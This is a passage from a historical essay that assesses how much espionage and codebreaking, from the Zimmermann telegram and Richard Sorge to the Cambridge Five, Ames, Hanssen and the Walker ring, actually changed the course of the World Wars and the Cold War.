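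Brooks is more convincing about the strategic result. Britain lost six major warships to Germany's two but still controlled the North Sea. A crushing victory might have released destroyers to fight the U-boats, which would have been useful in 1917, but the blockade of Germany did not depend on such a victory. The failure to pass on the decrypts therefore had little effect on the war, though it mattered a great deal to the battle.

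### Germany's offer to Mexico

In January 1917 Germany decided to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats would sink merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. Its leaders knew this might bring the United States into the war. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign minister, therefore approved a telegram telling the German minister in Mexico to offer Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. Germany would provide generous financial support and agree to let Mexico reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Mexico was also to invite Japan to join the alliance.

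Rinke (2014) writes in *Zimmermann Telegram* that President Venustiano Carranza of Mexico sounded out Germany in 1915 about joint action against Guatemala and British Honduras, and that the Mexican side later suggested acting against the United States. But war with such a powerful neighbour would have been suicidal, and Carranza turned down the offer Germany made in the telegram.

Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable at the start of the war. President Woodrow Wilson, who hoped to mediate a peace, let German diplomats send coded messages over the State Department's cables, which passed through London. On 16 January the German foreign ministry gave the American ambassador in Berlin the telegram, which contained the proposal for an attack on United States territory, and told him that it concerned Wilson's peace efforts. The State Department delivered it to the German embassy in Washington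 three days later.

Room 40 was secretly reading the American cables and found the telegram among them. Berlin had used a new code, 0075, which the British had only partly reconstructed. They could understand the proposal, but their decrypted text had gaps.

### The second copy

*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes three problems that Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, had to solve before Britain could show the telegram to the Americans. He had to keep the Germans from learning that Britain could read their codes, keep the Americans from learning that Britain was reading American cables, and convince the Americans that the telegram was real.

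Hall realised that the German embassy in Washington must have sent the telegram on to Mexico by commercial telegraph. The legation in Mexico did not have code 0075, so the embassy had used an older one, 13040, which the British could read almost completely. A contact in the Mexico City telegraph office obtained a copy. It filled the gaps in the earlier British decrypt and was dated 19 January, when the embassy had forwarded it, instead of 16 January, the date of the original. Hall could now say that the telegram had come from Mexico, which was true of this copy.

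Germany announced its submarine campaign on 31 January, and Wilson broke off relations on 3 February. The British waited more than two weeks, hoping that the United States would declare war without the telegram. On 22 February they gave it to Walter Page, the American ambassador in London, who informed Wilson two days later. The American government obtained its own coded copy from the Western Union office in Washington and sent it to London, where an American embassy official decoded it with Room 40's help. Wilson could then say truthfully that his own people had obtained and deciphered it.

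Newspapers published the telegram on 1 March. According to Rinke, most Americans at first took it for another Allied forgery. On 3 March Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine, for reasons historians still find hard to explain.

The deception also worked on the Germans. In a report dated 4 April, translated in the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article, official investigators reasoned that if the Americans had broken code 0075, they would have published the telegram with the earlier date. The investigators thought the Americans were unlikely to have broken code 13040 either, partly because the published text had no gaps. They suspected treason, and noted that the embassy in Washington had kept its codes in an old cabinet with a worn lock whose combination had not changed since 1902.

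### Using a secret by publishing it

The American decrypts of Japanese messages before Midway and during the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 were valuable because Japan did not know that the Americans had them. The Zimmermann telegram, by contrast, was valuable to Britain because of how the United States would react to Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico. Britain was not fighting Mexico and could not use the telegram to ambush an army, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Zimmermann Telegram and the U.S. Entry Into World War I* points out that the offer would have meant nothing if it had remained secret.

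The American public had to believe the telegram was real. An admiral can test a decrypt by sending out a patrol plane, but newspaper readers had no way to check the telegram, and they knew that Britain wanted them in the war. A government can reassure such readers by revealing how it got the information, but that is what it most wants to hide. Britain cleverly got around this by letting the Americans decode their own copy, so they could vouch for the text without knowing about the intercepted cables. Readers still had to trust their own government, and Zimmermann's admission that the telegram was genuine did more to convince them.

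Publishing intelligence also alerts the enemy to a leak. Once the telegram appeared in the press on 1 March 1917, the Germans were certain to investigate, and Hall could only try to direct their investigation away from the codebreaking. In the Second World War, the British used staged sightings to hide the codebreaking behind their attacks on Rommel's supply ships.

It therefore made sense to wait. Suppose Hall thought there was a four-in-five chance that submarine attacks alone would bring the United States into the war within weeks. Publishing at once would then probably have risked exposing the codebreaking unnecessarily. Waiting did little harm as long as the telegram would be just as shocking later, though a longer delay could have weakened its effect, because Mexico might have publicly refused the offer or Germany might have withdrawn it.

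### Did it bring the United States into the war?

Barbara Tuchman's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, written in 1957, made the telegram famous as the event that ended American neutrality. Tuchman accepted that Germany would eventually have provoked the United States into war anyway, but argued that by then the Allies might have had to negotiate. The *Cryptologic Quarterly* article similarly argues that American entry was probably coming and that the telegram greatly hastened it.

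The historian Thomas Boghardt disagreed in a 2012 book with the same title, which used documents unavailable to Tuchman. He found that the uproar was short and changed few minds about going to war, according to Ehrman's review for a CIA journal, *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013). He also surveyed newspaper editorials and found that few papers changed their position, according to The Washington Times' *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2012). The Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013) adds that opinion remained sharply divided.

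The order of events mostly supports Boghardt.

| 1917 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Germany announces unrestricted submarine warfare |
| 3 February | Wilson breaks off relations |
| 24 February | Page informs Wilson of the telegram |
| 25 February | A U-boat sinks the British liner *Laconia*, killing 12 people, two of them American |
| 26 February | Wilson asks Congress for authority to arm merchant ships |
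| 1 March | Newspapers publish the telegram |
| 16–18 March | U-boats sink three American merchant ships |
| 20 March | Wilson's cabinet unanimously favours war |
| 2 April | Wilson asks Congress to declare war |
| 6 April | The United States declares war |

Wilson already knew about the telegram on 26 February, when he asked Congress only for guns on merchant ships. Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Zimmermann Telegram* says that he had the telegram leaked to get this bill through Congress, but that the leak failed. The House of Representatives passed the bill overwhelmingly on the day of publication, and about a dozen senators then blocked it by talking until the session ended, so the bill's failure is weak evidence that the telegram had little effect. But Wilson waited another month after Zimmermann's admission to ask for war, and his cabinet advised it only after the sinkings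 in mid-March. His speech to Congress was mainly about submarines and mentioned the telegram briefly.

The size of the vote is another reason to doubt that the telegram was necessary. The House voted for war by 373 to 50, so 162 supporters would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. A telegram that changed few editorials is unlikely to have changed that many votes. Without it, however, Wilson might have expected more opposition and waited longer to ask Congress to declare war.

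Unrestricted submarine warfare was the essential cause of American entry into the war. U-boats would still have sunk American ships in March and afterwards if Germany had not sent the telegram. Germany would also have had little reason to send it without the submarine campaign, since it made the offer to Mexico in case that campaign brought the United States into the war. The telegram may have made the decision to go to war easier, especially in the south-western states that Germany had offered to Mexico.

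The Zimmermann telegram at most sped up American entry into the war, and Boghardt's evidence suggests that its effect was marginal. The sinkings of March 1917 were already pushing Wilson towards war, so without the telegram the United States would probably have entered only a few weeks later, and American troops did not reach France in large numbers until 1918. By Tuchman's argument about timing, the telegram would have been decisive if it had brought American entry forward by many months, because the Allies were running short of money and U-boats were sinking a great deal of their shipping that spring.

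## Richard Sorge and the Soviet troops moved west in 1941

In the summer of 1941 the Soviet Union was losing to Germany in the west while about 650,000 of its soldiers guarded the east against Japan. Stalin could move some of them west if he had reliable news that Japan would not attack. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, sent such news, and many writers credit him with saving Moscow.

How much such news matters depends on how badly the other front needs the troops. Suppose that moving 20 divisions west gains 2 arbitrary units of advantage, and that their absence loses 10 if the eastern enemy attacks. Moving them makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10). A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent will leave them in place, and a spy who persuades it that the chance is 10 per cent will change its decision. But if the western front is close to collapse,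 the same divisions might gain 5 there. Moving them then makes sense at any risk below 50 per cent, so the government would do it even without the spy's report.

### The ring in Tokyo

Sorge had a German father and a Russian mother, fought for Germany in the First World War and then became a communist. He joined Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, in 1929. Shimizu, a historian at Japan's defence research institute, writes in the study *Undecided Decision* that Sorge arrived in Tokyo in September 1933 and worked there as a correspondent for German newspapers.

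Sorge's best German source was Eugen Ott, who became ambassador in 1938 and did not know that Sorge was a spy. The historian Stuart Goldman writes for HistoryNet that Ott showed Sorge drafts of his cables and asked for his opinion before sending them to Berlin. Sorge's best Japanese source was Hotsumi Ozaki, a journalist and expert on China who advised Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and had an office in his official residence. Matthews notes in *Meet a Bad Man Who Became a Truly Great Spy* that Ott spoke regularly to Hitler, and Ozaki to Konoe. Sorge passed off Ozaki's opinions as his own at the embassy, so the diplomats valued him more and told him more. A painter, Yotoku Miyagi, collected news of troop movements, and Max Clausen sent the reports to Moscow by radio.

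Sorge had already helped Moscow judge Japan's intentions during the border battles of 1938 and 1939, when he reported that the Japanese government did not want a general war. Goldman argues that this encouraged Stalin to hit the Japanese army hard.

### North or south

The Japanese army regarded the Soviet Union as its main enemy but was not strong enough to defeat it alone. The German invasion of 22 June 1941 gave it an opportunity. The foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, wanted to attack at once, while others wanted to advance south towards the oil and rubber of the European colonies in South-East Asia. On 2 July a conference attended by the Emperor approved an advance into southern French Indochina and secret preparations for an attack on the Soviet Union. Japanese officers compared the Soviet Union to a persimmon, and those who wanted to wait said Japan should act only when it was ripe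 enough to fall.

Sorge reported the decision the next day. He correctly said that Japan would send troops to Saigon and keep to its neutrality pact with the Soviet Union. But he added that Ozaki expected Japan to enter the war within six weeks, and that the German military attaché expected an attack on Vladivostok sooner. Shimizu thinks the report accurately reflected the indecision in Tokyo but probably alarmed Moscow more than it reassured it.

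The telegrams in the timeline come from *Richard Sorge* (Shimizu and Oleson, 2024), and the transfers come from the historian Nigel Askey's *The Siberian Divisions and the Battle for Moscow in 1941-42*. From August onwards, the last column counts each division in the month it joined an army in the west, so it had left the east earlier.

| 1941 | In Tokyo | What Sorge reported | Divisions moved west |
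|---|---|---|---|
| June | 22nd: news arrives of the German invasion | Late June: Japan will wait and see | 11 |
| July | 2nd: conference keeps both options open; 7th: army orders a huge mobilisation | 3rd: Japan may attack within six weeks; 12th: it will attack if the Red Army is defeated, and otherwise stay neutral | 3 |
| August | 9th: headquarters cancels the attack | 11th: the army might attack without the government's consent; 23rd: an attack near Vladivostok is still possible | None |
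| September | 6th: conference decides to prepare for war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands | 11th: Ott has lost hope of an attack that year; 14th: Japan has probably given up the attack | 3 |
| October and November | 16 October: Konoe resigns; 18 October: police arrest Sorge | 4 October: Japan will certainly not attack that year | 11 |

Sorge was slow to learn that the danger had passed, and was still urging the Soviet army to stay fully alert two days after headquarters cancelled the attack. Goldman quotes a message Sorge drafted on 25 or 26 August, which said Ozaki had learned that the high command had decided against war that year. But the draft is weak evidence of what Moscow received. Saitō writes in *A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy* (2023), an article on the declassified telegrams, that Clausen had lost his enthusiasm for the work and was cutting Sorge's reports before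 sending them.

Some of the ring's best evidence came from the railways. An invading army would have had to rebuild the Trans-Siberian line, because its tracks were wider than those in Manchuria. In July the Kwantung Army, Japan's army in Manchuria, asked the South Manchuria Railway for 3,000 skilled engineers for the work. It later reduced the request to 1,500, and by mid-September to 50. Ozaki, who had friends at the railway company, went to Manchuria in early September to investigate.

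### Which divisions moved

Askey counts 28 divisions that moved west from the eastern half of the country between 23 June and the end of December. Half of them moved in June and July, when Sorge was reporting that Japan might attack. Nine of these had been in transit or under orders to move when Germany invaded. They came from the Urals and Siberian military districts, and the six from Siberia were fighting west of Moscow before the end of July. When the Germans began their final advance on the city in October, two of those six were about to be destroyed and the others were badly worn down.

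That leaves 14 divisions whose transfer Sorge's later reports could have influenced. Three came from Central Asia, where they had not been guarding against Japan. Of the other 11, three joined armies near Leningrad or on the Finnish front in September, so they probably left before his message of 14 September. Three more went to the Leningrad region in October and November. Only five divisions that had been facing Japan joined the armies defending Moscow: three rifle divisions, one tank division and one mechanised division.

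Askey goes further and calls the whole story a myth, partly because only two of the rifle divisions sent to Moscow had many Siberian soldiers. But where the soldiers were born has no bearing on Sorge's importance, which depends on whether news about Japan allowed divisions to leave the Far East.

Other counts are higher. Goldman writes that 15 infantry and three cavalry divisions left the Far East in the two months after Sorge's September message. *Who saved Moscow in 1941*, a Russian article in Military Review, also counts 18 divisions, but in a different mix and over the period from 22 June to 5 December. It says they were almost at full strength and had about 123,000 men in total, but that is fewer than 7,000 per division, which seems too low. Its count probably includes five divisions that had left the Far East before the German invasion. Without those five, the average would be more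 than 9,000 men, and the count of 13 would be close to Askey's figure.

The Soviets called up reservists to replace the men they transferred, and by 20 December they had about 1.16 million men in the east, far more than before the war. But the quality of the force fell because they had sent away trained divisions, more than 2,000 tanks and many aircraft. Matthews, whom Oleson quotes, claims that Stalin moved more than half of the available troops in Siberia to defend Moscow, but the 123,000 men transferred were less than a fifth of the force that had been facing Japan in June.

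The reinforcement made sense because Japan's restraint depended partly on Soviet strength. Japanese planners hoped that Stalin would halve his infantry in the east, making an attack much more attractive. If he had emptied the border in response to reports that Japan was waiting, he might have given Japan an opportunity to attack. This danger faded in the autumn because the Japanese army needed to start by early September to finish the first stage of its campaign before the Siberian winter.

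### Whether Moscow believed him

The Soviet leadership had dismissed Sorge's warnings of the German invasion, and Goldman thinks it began to trust him once they proved correct. Goldman quotes a senior intelligence officer who wrote on the July report that the information "can be trusted", but Shimizu found no telegram with that note in the main published collection. According to Oleson, Stalin's initials appear on the archive copy of the telegram of 12 July. They suggest that he saw it but not that he acted on it.

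There is better evidence of distrust. Yan Berzin, the GRU chief who had recruited Sorge, had died in Stalin's purges as a supposed traitor. Konstantin Kolganov, who was in effect running the GRU in 1941, wrote a memorandum on the "political distrust" of Sorge, suggesting that Berzin's circle might have betrayed the ring. Kolganov also wrote that the report of 14 September, which supposedly released the divisions, needed careful checking against other sources.

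Even a trusted report could not have removed all doubt. The Kwantung Army had begun conquering Manchuria in 1931 without permission from Tokyo, so a government decision did not guarantee what the army would do. Sorge had also reported that about 700,000 Japanese troops would stay in Manchuria, ready for a possible attack in the spring. In a 2022 commentary for NIDS, the Japanese defence institute, Shimizu adds that the GRU thought Japan and the United States might still reach a compromise, which could have freed Japan to turn north. Shimizu concludes that Moscow could not relax until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and that there is "no proof" that Sorge affected Soviet strategy.

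Moscow had another source on Japan that Stalin probably trusted more. A Japanese diplomat, Kozo Izumi, had sold the Soviets Japanese codebooks and supplied new ones when the codes changed. Peter Tasker's *Soviet and Russian Espionage against Japan*, a review of James Brown's 2025 book *Cracking the Crab*, reports that messages decrypted with these codebooks had revealed Japan's plans before Sorge did. If so, Moscow would have learned much the same thing without Sorge. Brown considers Izumi's contribution greater than Sorge's.

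Without the codebooks as well, Stalin would have had much less to go on, but some evidence was public. Japan had occupied southern Indochina in July, and the United States and Britain had responded by cutting off its oil, which gave Japan a strong reason to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Soviet generals also knew when the Siberian winter would make a Japanese attack harder.

### What stopped the Germans

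The five divisions were a small part of the force that saved Moscow. By Askey's count, the Soviet Union raised and deployed 182 new rifle divisions, 43 militia divisions and 62 tank brigades in the second half of 1941. That is about 16 new rifle and militia divisions for every division that moved west from August onwards. German planners had not expected mobilization on this scale. Megargee writes in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that they estimated the Red Army at 2 million men, when it had more than 5 million by the start of the invasion.

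The Germans were also exhausted and short of supplies after five months of fighting, and Oleson notes that the winter was the coldest of the century in Europe. The cold would have made Moscow harder to take even if its defenders had been somewhat weaker, but Soviet troops still had to hold the line and counter-attack to stop the German advance.

Counting divisions nevertheless understates the value of trained troops in October. The Germans had just surrounded several Soviet armies around Vyazma, most of the new formations were not yet ready, and few troops stood between the Germans and Moscow. The 32nd Rifle Division, from the Far East, helped to hold the road to the city at Borodino in October, and could well have been worth several newly formed divisions arriving in December. But to reach Borodino in time, it had probably spent part of September on the railway, so its orders may have come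 before Sorge's message of 14 September.

The German advance on Moscow also gave Stalin a reason to move troops. With the capital under threat, he could reasonably have accepted a much higher risk in the east than in the summer. The timing of the transfers therefore fits Sorge's reports and the crisis at Moscow equally well.

Sorge's reports were decisive only if, without them, Stalin would have kept the five divisions in the east, Moscow would have fallen as a result, and the Soviet Union would have lost the war or accepted German terms. Even the first of these is unlikely, because Stalin also had the decrypts and Moscow was in crisis. On present evidence, Sorge's contribution was marginal. Soviet intelligence on Japan as a whole, including the decrypts, may have brought trained troops to Moscow some weeks sooner. An order from Stalin citing Sorge's telegrams would strengthen the case that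 his reports mattered, but none has come to light, and much of the evidence is still in closed GRU files.

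## Spies inside intelligence services

Sorge reported on what governments intended to do. Other Soviet agents worked inside the British and American intelligence services, where they could find out who was spying on the Soviet Union and what those spies had learned.

A mole can name a service's agents so that the other side can arrest them, and can warn a fellow spy whom the service is about to catch. A mole can also reveal how much the service knows, so that the other side can change a code or move a missile. A mole can even help the other side feed the service false reports, by describing how the service checks its sources and which reports it believes. The British had that kind of feedback from Ultra when they deceived the Germans before Normandy.

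Acting on a mole's information puts the mole in danger. If a mole names ten agents and the other side arrests them all in one summer, it stops the leaks at once, but the mole's service will guess that somebody betrayed them. If the other side arrests two straight away and two more each year, the mole is safer, but the last two agents keep spying for another four years.

### The Cambridge Five

Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross all went to Cambridge University, and Soviet intelligence recruited them between 1934 and 1937. According to Cambridge University Library's *'The Distemper of the Thirties'*, all five had joined the Foreign Office or the security services by the end of 1940. They worked separately to a large extent, according to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, an introduction to released MI5 files, although people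 usually call them a spy ring. The table draws mainly on a 2007 article in The New York Review of Books and on Lownie's study of Burgess, *Stalin's Englishman*.

| Spy | Main posts | What he could give Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Philby | MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, including its anti-Soviet section; liaison officer in Washington from 1949 | Operations against the Soviet Union and the progress of spy hunts |
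| Maclean | Foreign Office, including the embassies in Paris and Washington | Diplomatic telegrams and Anglo-American talks on atomic policy |
| Burgess | BBC and Foreign Office | Cabinet papers, military plans and negotiating positions |
| Blunt | MI5 | German plans learned from Ultra, and the British use of double agents |
| Cairncross | Secretary to the minister Lord Hankey; Bletchley Park | News of the British atomic bomb project, and decrypted German messages |

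Philby's most useful service to Moscow may have been protecting himself. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to defect and name Soviet agents in Britain. MI6 sent Philby to handle the case, and Philby warned Moscow. Soviet agents seized Volkov and his wife and executed them. If Volkov had reached London, the British might have caught Philby six years before they first seriously suspected him, and perhaps caught some of the other agents too.

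In 1951 Philby learned that Venona, a project to decode wartime Soviet cables, had produced evidence pointing to Maclean. He sent Burgess from Washington to London to oversee Maclean's escape, but Burgess fled to Moscow too. Because Burgess had been living in Philby's house, suspicion fell on Philby at once, and Moscow lost its man in Washington. The British could not prove the case against Philby, and in 1955 Harold Macmillan cleared him in the House of Commons, according to Cambridge University Library's *Uncovering the 'Cambridge Five'*. Philby defected in 1963.

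Some of the damage blamed on Philby would probably have happened anyway. From 1949 Britain sent anti-communist exiles into Albania, where the regime caught and executed them. S. J. Hamrick, a former American diplomat, argued in a 2004 book that Philby had little to do with this, since the first landings came before he reached Washington. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees, having met a former Albanian secret police officer who said his agents had penetrated all the exile groups.

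Lownie reports that Burgess passed on 4,604 documents between 1941 and 1945. He handed over more than 300 in five weeks at the end of 1947, around the time British, American, French and Soviet foreign ministers met in London to discuss Germany. The Soviet delegation could have known the British position during the talks, but the conference broke up without agreement, and the Western powers later created a West German state, which Stalin did not want. In 1945, Burgess had also supplied telegrams about the composition of a new Polish government. They could have helped the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to negotiate, but the Soviet army already occupied Poland.

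### Why Moscow suspected a trick

In 1942 Soviet intelligence asked one of its officers, Elena Modrzhinskaya, to judge whether the Cambridge spies were reliable. She thought the material was too good to be true. British intelligence had let former communists into its most secret offices and had apparently failed to notice thousands of documents leaving the building. The spies had also not exposed a single valuable British agent in the Soviet Union.

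Philby had also given Moscow a decrypted telegram from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin without its last paragraph, which suggested that Hitler might seek a separate peace with Stalin. Moscow had a complete copy from another source. Philby explained that poor radio reception had garbled the end, but his superiors did not believe him. Modrzhinskaya concluded that Philby, Burgess, Blunt and Cairncross were British plants who were manipulating Maclean.

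Her strongest evidence was that the spies had exposed no British agents, since plants would certainly have protected them. But genuine spies would also have named nobody if Britain had no agents to name, and Lownie says it had none because the Foreign Office had banned covert work against its new ally. Moscow sent eight men to London to catch the spies meeting their supposed British controllers. None of them spoke English, they wore conspicuously Russian clothes, and they found nothing.

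Moscow kept taking the documents. Its officers reasoned that even planted agents would have to supply some genuine material to stay credible, and they feared punishment if they dismissed loyal spies by mistake. This was sensible, but it meant that the most surprising reports, which might have been the most valuable, were also the easiest to disbelieve. The volume was also a problem, and according to Lownie, much of what Burgess supplied was never translated.

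Hamrick suggested that British officers later used Philby to deceive Moscow by letting him see exaggerated accounts of American readiness for nuclear war. A service that has discovered a mole can deceive an adversary this way, but Hamrick admitted that no document supports the story.

### Kursk and Korea

Cairncross probably contributed only marginally to the Soviet victory at Kursk in July 1943, although some writers credit him with helping to win it. He copied decrypted German messages at Bletchley, and on the usual account they revealed the coming offensive and the airfields that would support it. These decrypts were probably useful, partly because Moscow could compare them with the disguised summaries that Britain was sending officially. But on 8 April, almost three months before the attack, Marshal Georgy Zhukov told Stalin that he expected one around Kursk. The Soviet-held bulge in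 the front line there was an obvious target, and the Germans kept postponing the attack while the Soviets dug in.

The spies allegedly made it safer for China to enter the Korean War in October 1950 by telling Moscow that the Western allies would not attack China. Maclean took charge of the Foreign Office's American department only in November, after Chinese troops had crossed into Korea, but Philby and Burgess were already in Washington and could have reported earlier. However, Lownie notes that people were openly discussing the Yalu River, the Chinese border, as the limit of Western operations.

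In 1956 an MI5 officer told an American colleague that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that Burgess or Maclean had passed on information about the war. MI5 had reason to play down the damage, so this denial is weaker evidence than the public discussion of the limit.

The flight of Burgess and Maclean may have hurt Britain more than any single document they supplied. Lownie writes that it undermined Anglo-American intelligence cooperation until at least 1955, and quotes a senior MI6 officer who recalled that the Americans "stopped giving us anything". This benefited Moscow, but it did not end the alliance.

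The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Lownie quotes, asked of all this material, "But so what?" Lownie replies that Burgess also recruited spies and influenced policy, which is true but does not show that any settlement turned out differently. Apart from their atomic reports, the Cambridge Five had little effect on the outcome of the Second World War or the Cold War. This judgment could change if Russian archives showed that Stalin altered his demands because of something the Five sent.

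### Ames and the losses of 1985

Aldrich Ames worked in the CIA division that ran operations against the Soviet Union. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that on 13 June 1985 he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources. He had carried the documents out of headquarters in plastic bags. He did this partly to protect himself, because sources inside the KGB were the most likely to expose him to the CIA.

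The KGB arrested the agents so quickly that the CIA soon realised something was wrong. The committee counted more than 20 lost operations. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who was also helping the KGB, could plausibly be blamed for fewer than half of them. The CIA's own spy-catchers had assumed that the KGB would never endanger a mole by arresting everybody he had named. Ames said his handlers told him that they regretted the arrests, but that their political leaders felt they had little choice.

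The CIA Inspector General concluded that the agency had lost "essentially its entire cadre of Soviet sources". It still took almost nine years to arrest Ames. He paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000, and passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. The search for a mole almost stopped between 1988 and 1990, when the officers working on it had other duties. The KGB also encouraged the CIA to look elsewhere by having one of its officers, Alexander Zhomov, pretend to change sides in 1987 and supply false documents that attributed the arrests of CIA sources to good surveillance and luck.

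### Hanssen and the value of a second mole

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly on catching Soviet spies, sold secrets in three periods between 1979 and 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, found that he had exposed dozens of sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed. He also handed over American strategies for nuclear war and details of new weapons, and revealed that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a senior diplomat it suspected of helping the KGB.

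The FBI spent years searching the CIA for a Moscow spy who was one of the FBI's own agents, Robert Hanssen. It investigated an innocent CIA officer and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. In 1999 Hanssen found the case in the FBI's computer system and decided to warn the Russians so that they could save the officer.

The KGB already knew some of what Hanssen revealed. In October 1985 he named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were spying for the FBI, but Ames had named them in June. Information from either Hanssen or Ames alone would probably have led the KGB to arrest the two officers, so adding together everything that each mole betrayed would count some losses twice.

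A second mole can make the first more believable. In his first period of spying, Hanssen betrayed an FBI source in the GRU, usually identified as General Dmitri Polyakov. The Soviets did not arrest Polyakov until 1986, after Ames had named him too. They may have wanted confirmation before arresting a general.

### Reports from agents the KGB controlled

Once the KGB knew who the CIA's agents were, it could force some of them to send false reports, or it could offer the CIA new agents of its own. Deutch (1995), then director of the CIA, wrote in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that officials had not been told when sensitive reports came from sources the agency knew or suspected were under KGB control.

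Deutch gave more detail that December. According to Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA had sent out 35 reports without properly disclosing that they came from Soviet double agents, and 60 more from agents it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to a president. Three former directors defended themselves in the Los Angeles Times, saying they could not have known that the KGB controlled these agents until they understood the losses of 1985 and 1986. This may excuse the directors, but some of the officers who distributed the reports knew or suspected that the KGB controlled the agents.

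The Independent reported fears that the United States had wasted "billions of dollars" on weapons to match Soviet advances that did not exist, but Deutch's inquiry found that the effect on individual weapons programmes was either negligible or "measurable, but only on the margin". It also found no major case in which the Soviets had manoeuvred Western negotiators into an arms-control concession. Yet Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) quotes Deutch as saying that the tainted material had a "substantial role in shaping the debate" about Russian military strength. Both findings can be true, because a report can make officials more worried about an enemy without leading them to buy a particular aircraft.

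It is also doubtful that Moscow gained from looking stronger than it was. An exaggerated threat might have made Washington more cautious, but it could equally have made Congress more willing to pay for weapons that the Soviet Union could not afford to match.

### The Walker ring

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist, not an intelligence officer. In late 1967 he began selling the Soviets the keys to the navy's cipher machines. He later recruited his son, his brother and his friend Jerry Whitworth. The ring lasted until May 1985, when the FBI arrested Walker after a tip from his former wife.

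Anyone with a cipher machine and the right key can read a message as easily as its intended recipient. The Soviets had a chance to study American machines after January 1968, when North Korea captured the spy ship *Pueblo* with several of them on board. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB defector whose information exposed Howard, said the keys had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

In peacetime the Soviets learned from the messages how the American navy operated. They probably also learned how easily it could track Soviet submarines, which gave them a reason to make the submarines quieter. In a war, they could have used the same access to find out where American ships were heading, much as American submarines had used decrypts to find Japanese convoys. Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, judged that the ring could have had "war-winning implications".

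That judgement assumes the Soviets could have got the keys in time. Walker delivered his film only occasionally, so they probably read many of the messages months late. To follow a battle, they would have needed keys before the navy began using them, and a courier who could still travel in wartime. The Americans might also have become suspicious of their losses and changed the system. If the war had turned nuclear, reading naval messages might have made little difference.

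The advantage the Soviet Union gained from the Walker ring was mostly useful in a war, so its value depended on how likely a war was. If the chance was 1 per cent a year, there was about a one-in-six chance of a war over 17 years (1 − 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.16). The advantage could not deter the Americans while it was secret, and revealing it would have prompted them to change their ciphers. Short of war, it could have affected the wider contest mainly by making Soviet leaders bolder, and there is no good evidence that it did. The ring shifted the strategic balance towards the Soviet Union for years, but it had little effect on the outcome because the Soviets never had occasion to use most of what they gained.

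### Penkovsky and Tolkachev

The West also had spies inside Soviet intelligence, including Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB engineer known as Farewell, and Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel who worked for MI6 and the CIA from April 1961 until his arrest in October 1962. Penkovsky told them that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied. American satellite photographs pointed to the same conclusion in 1961, so the United States would soon have learned this without him.

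Penkovsky also supplied manuals for Soviet missiles. In October 1962 an American U-2 aircraft photographed missile sites in Cuba, and analysts used the manuals to help identify the weapons and estimate when they would be ready to fire. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

The photographs revealed the sites, and analysts had other information about the missiles, including pictures from parades in Moscow. Penkovsky's material therefore probably made their estimates faster and more certain without changing the settlement, so it would count as accelerating. It would count as decisive if, without it, Kennedy would have doubted that he had time to negotiate and would have bombed the sites.

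Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a radar design institute in Moscow, photographed documents about the radars and weapons of Soviet fighters for the CIA from 1979 to 1985. Some of these aircraft were still in development, so American designers could prepare countermeasures before they entered service. The US Air Force estimated that his information had saved it about $2 billion. Soviet industry said it had saved a similar amount, $2.2 billion in research costs, through its entire programme of collecting Western technology from 1976 to 1980. Both figures are imprecise because they came from people who had reason to value the material highly.

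The KGB arrested Tolkachev in June 1985, probably because Howard had betrayed him, and later executed him. His information sped up American weapons development and made it cheaper. Like Walker's keys, it would have been far more useful in a war between the superpowers. American pilots may have benefited in 1991, when Iraq flew Soviet-built fighters, but the United States had an overwhelming advantage in that war anyway.

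### Why the losses did not decide the Cold War

The KGB destroyed almost the whole American spy network in the Soviet Union in 1985 and 1986, but this did not prevent the Soviet collapse in 1991. Catching foreign agents stopped leaks, but it could not make Soviet factories more productive or persuade Poles and East Germans to accept communist rule. The United States could also still use satellites to count missile silos and submarines.

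Satellites were much less help in understanding what Soviet leaders wanted. Risen reports that, in Deutch's view, losing the agents made it harder to understand relations between Mikhail Gorbachev and communist hard-liners, and later to predict Boris Yeltsin's intentions. Better information might have led Washington to trust Gorbachev sooner or to offer different terms. But Gorbachev's decision not to use force in Eastern Europe in 1989 did not depend on how well the CIA understood him. Ames and Hanssen were disastrous for the American intelligence services and the people they betrayed, but had little effect on the outcome of the Cold War.

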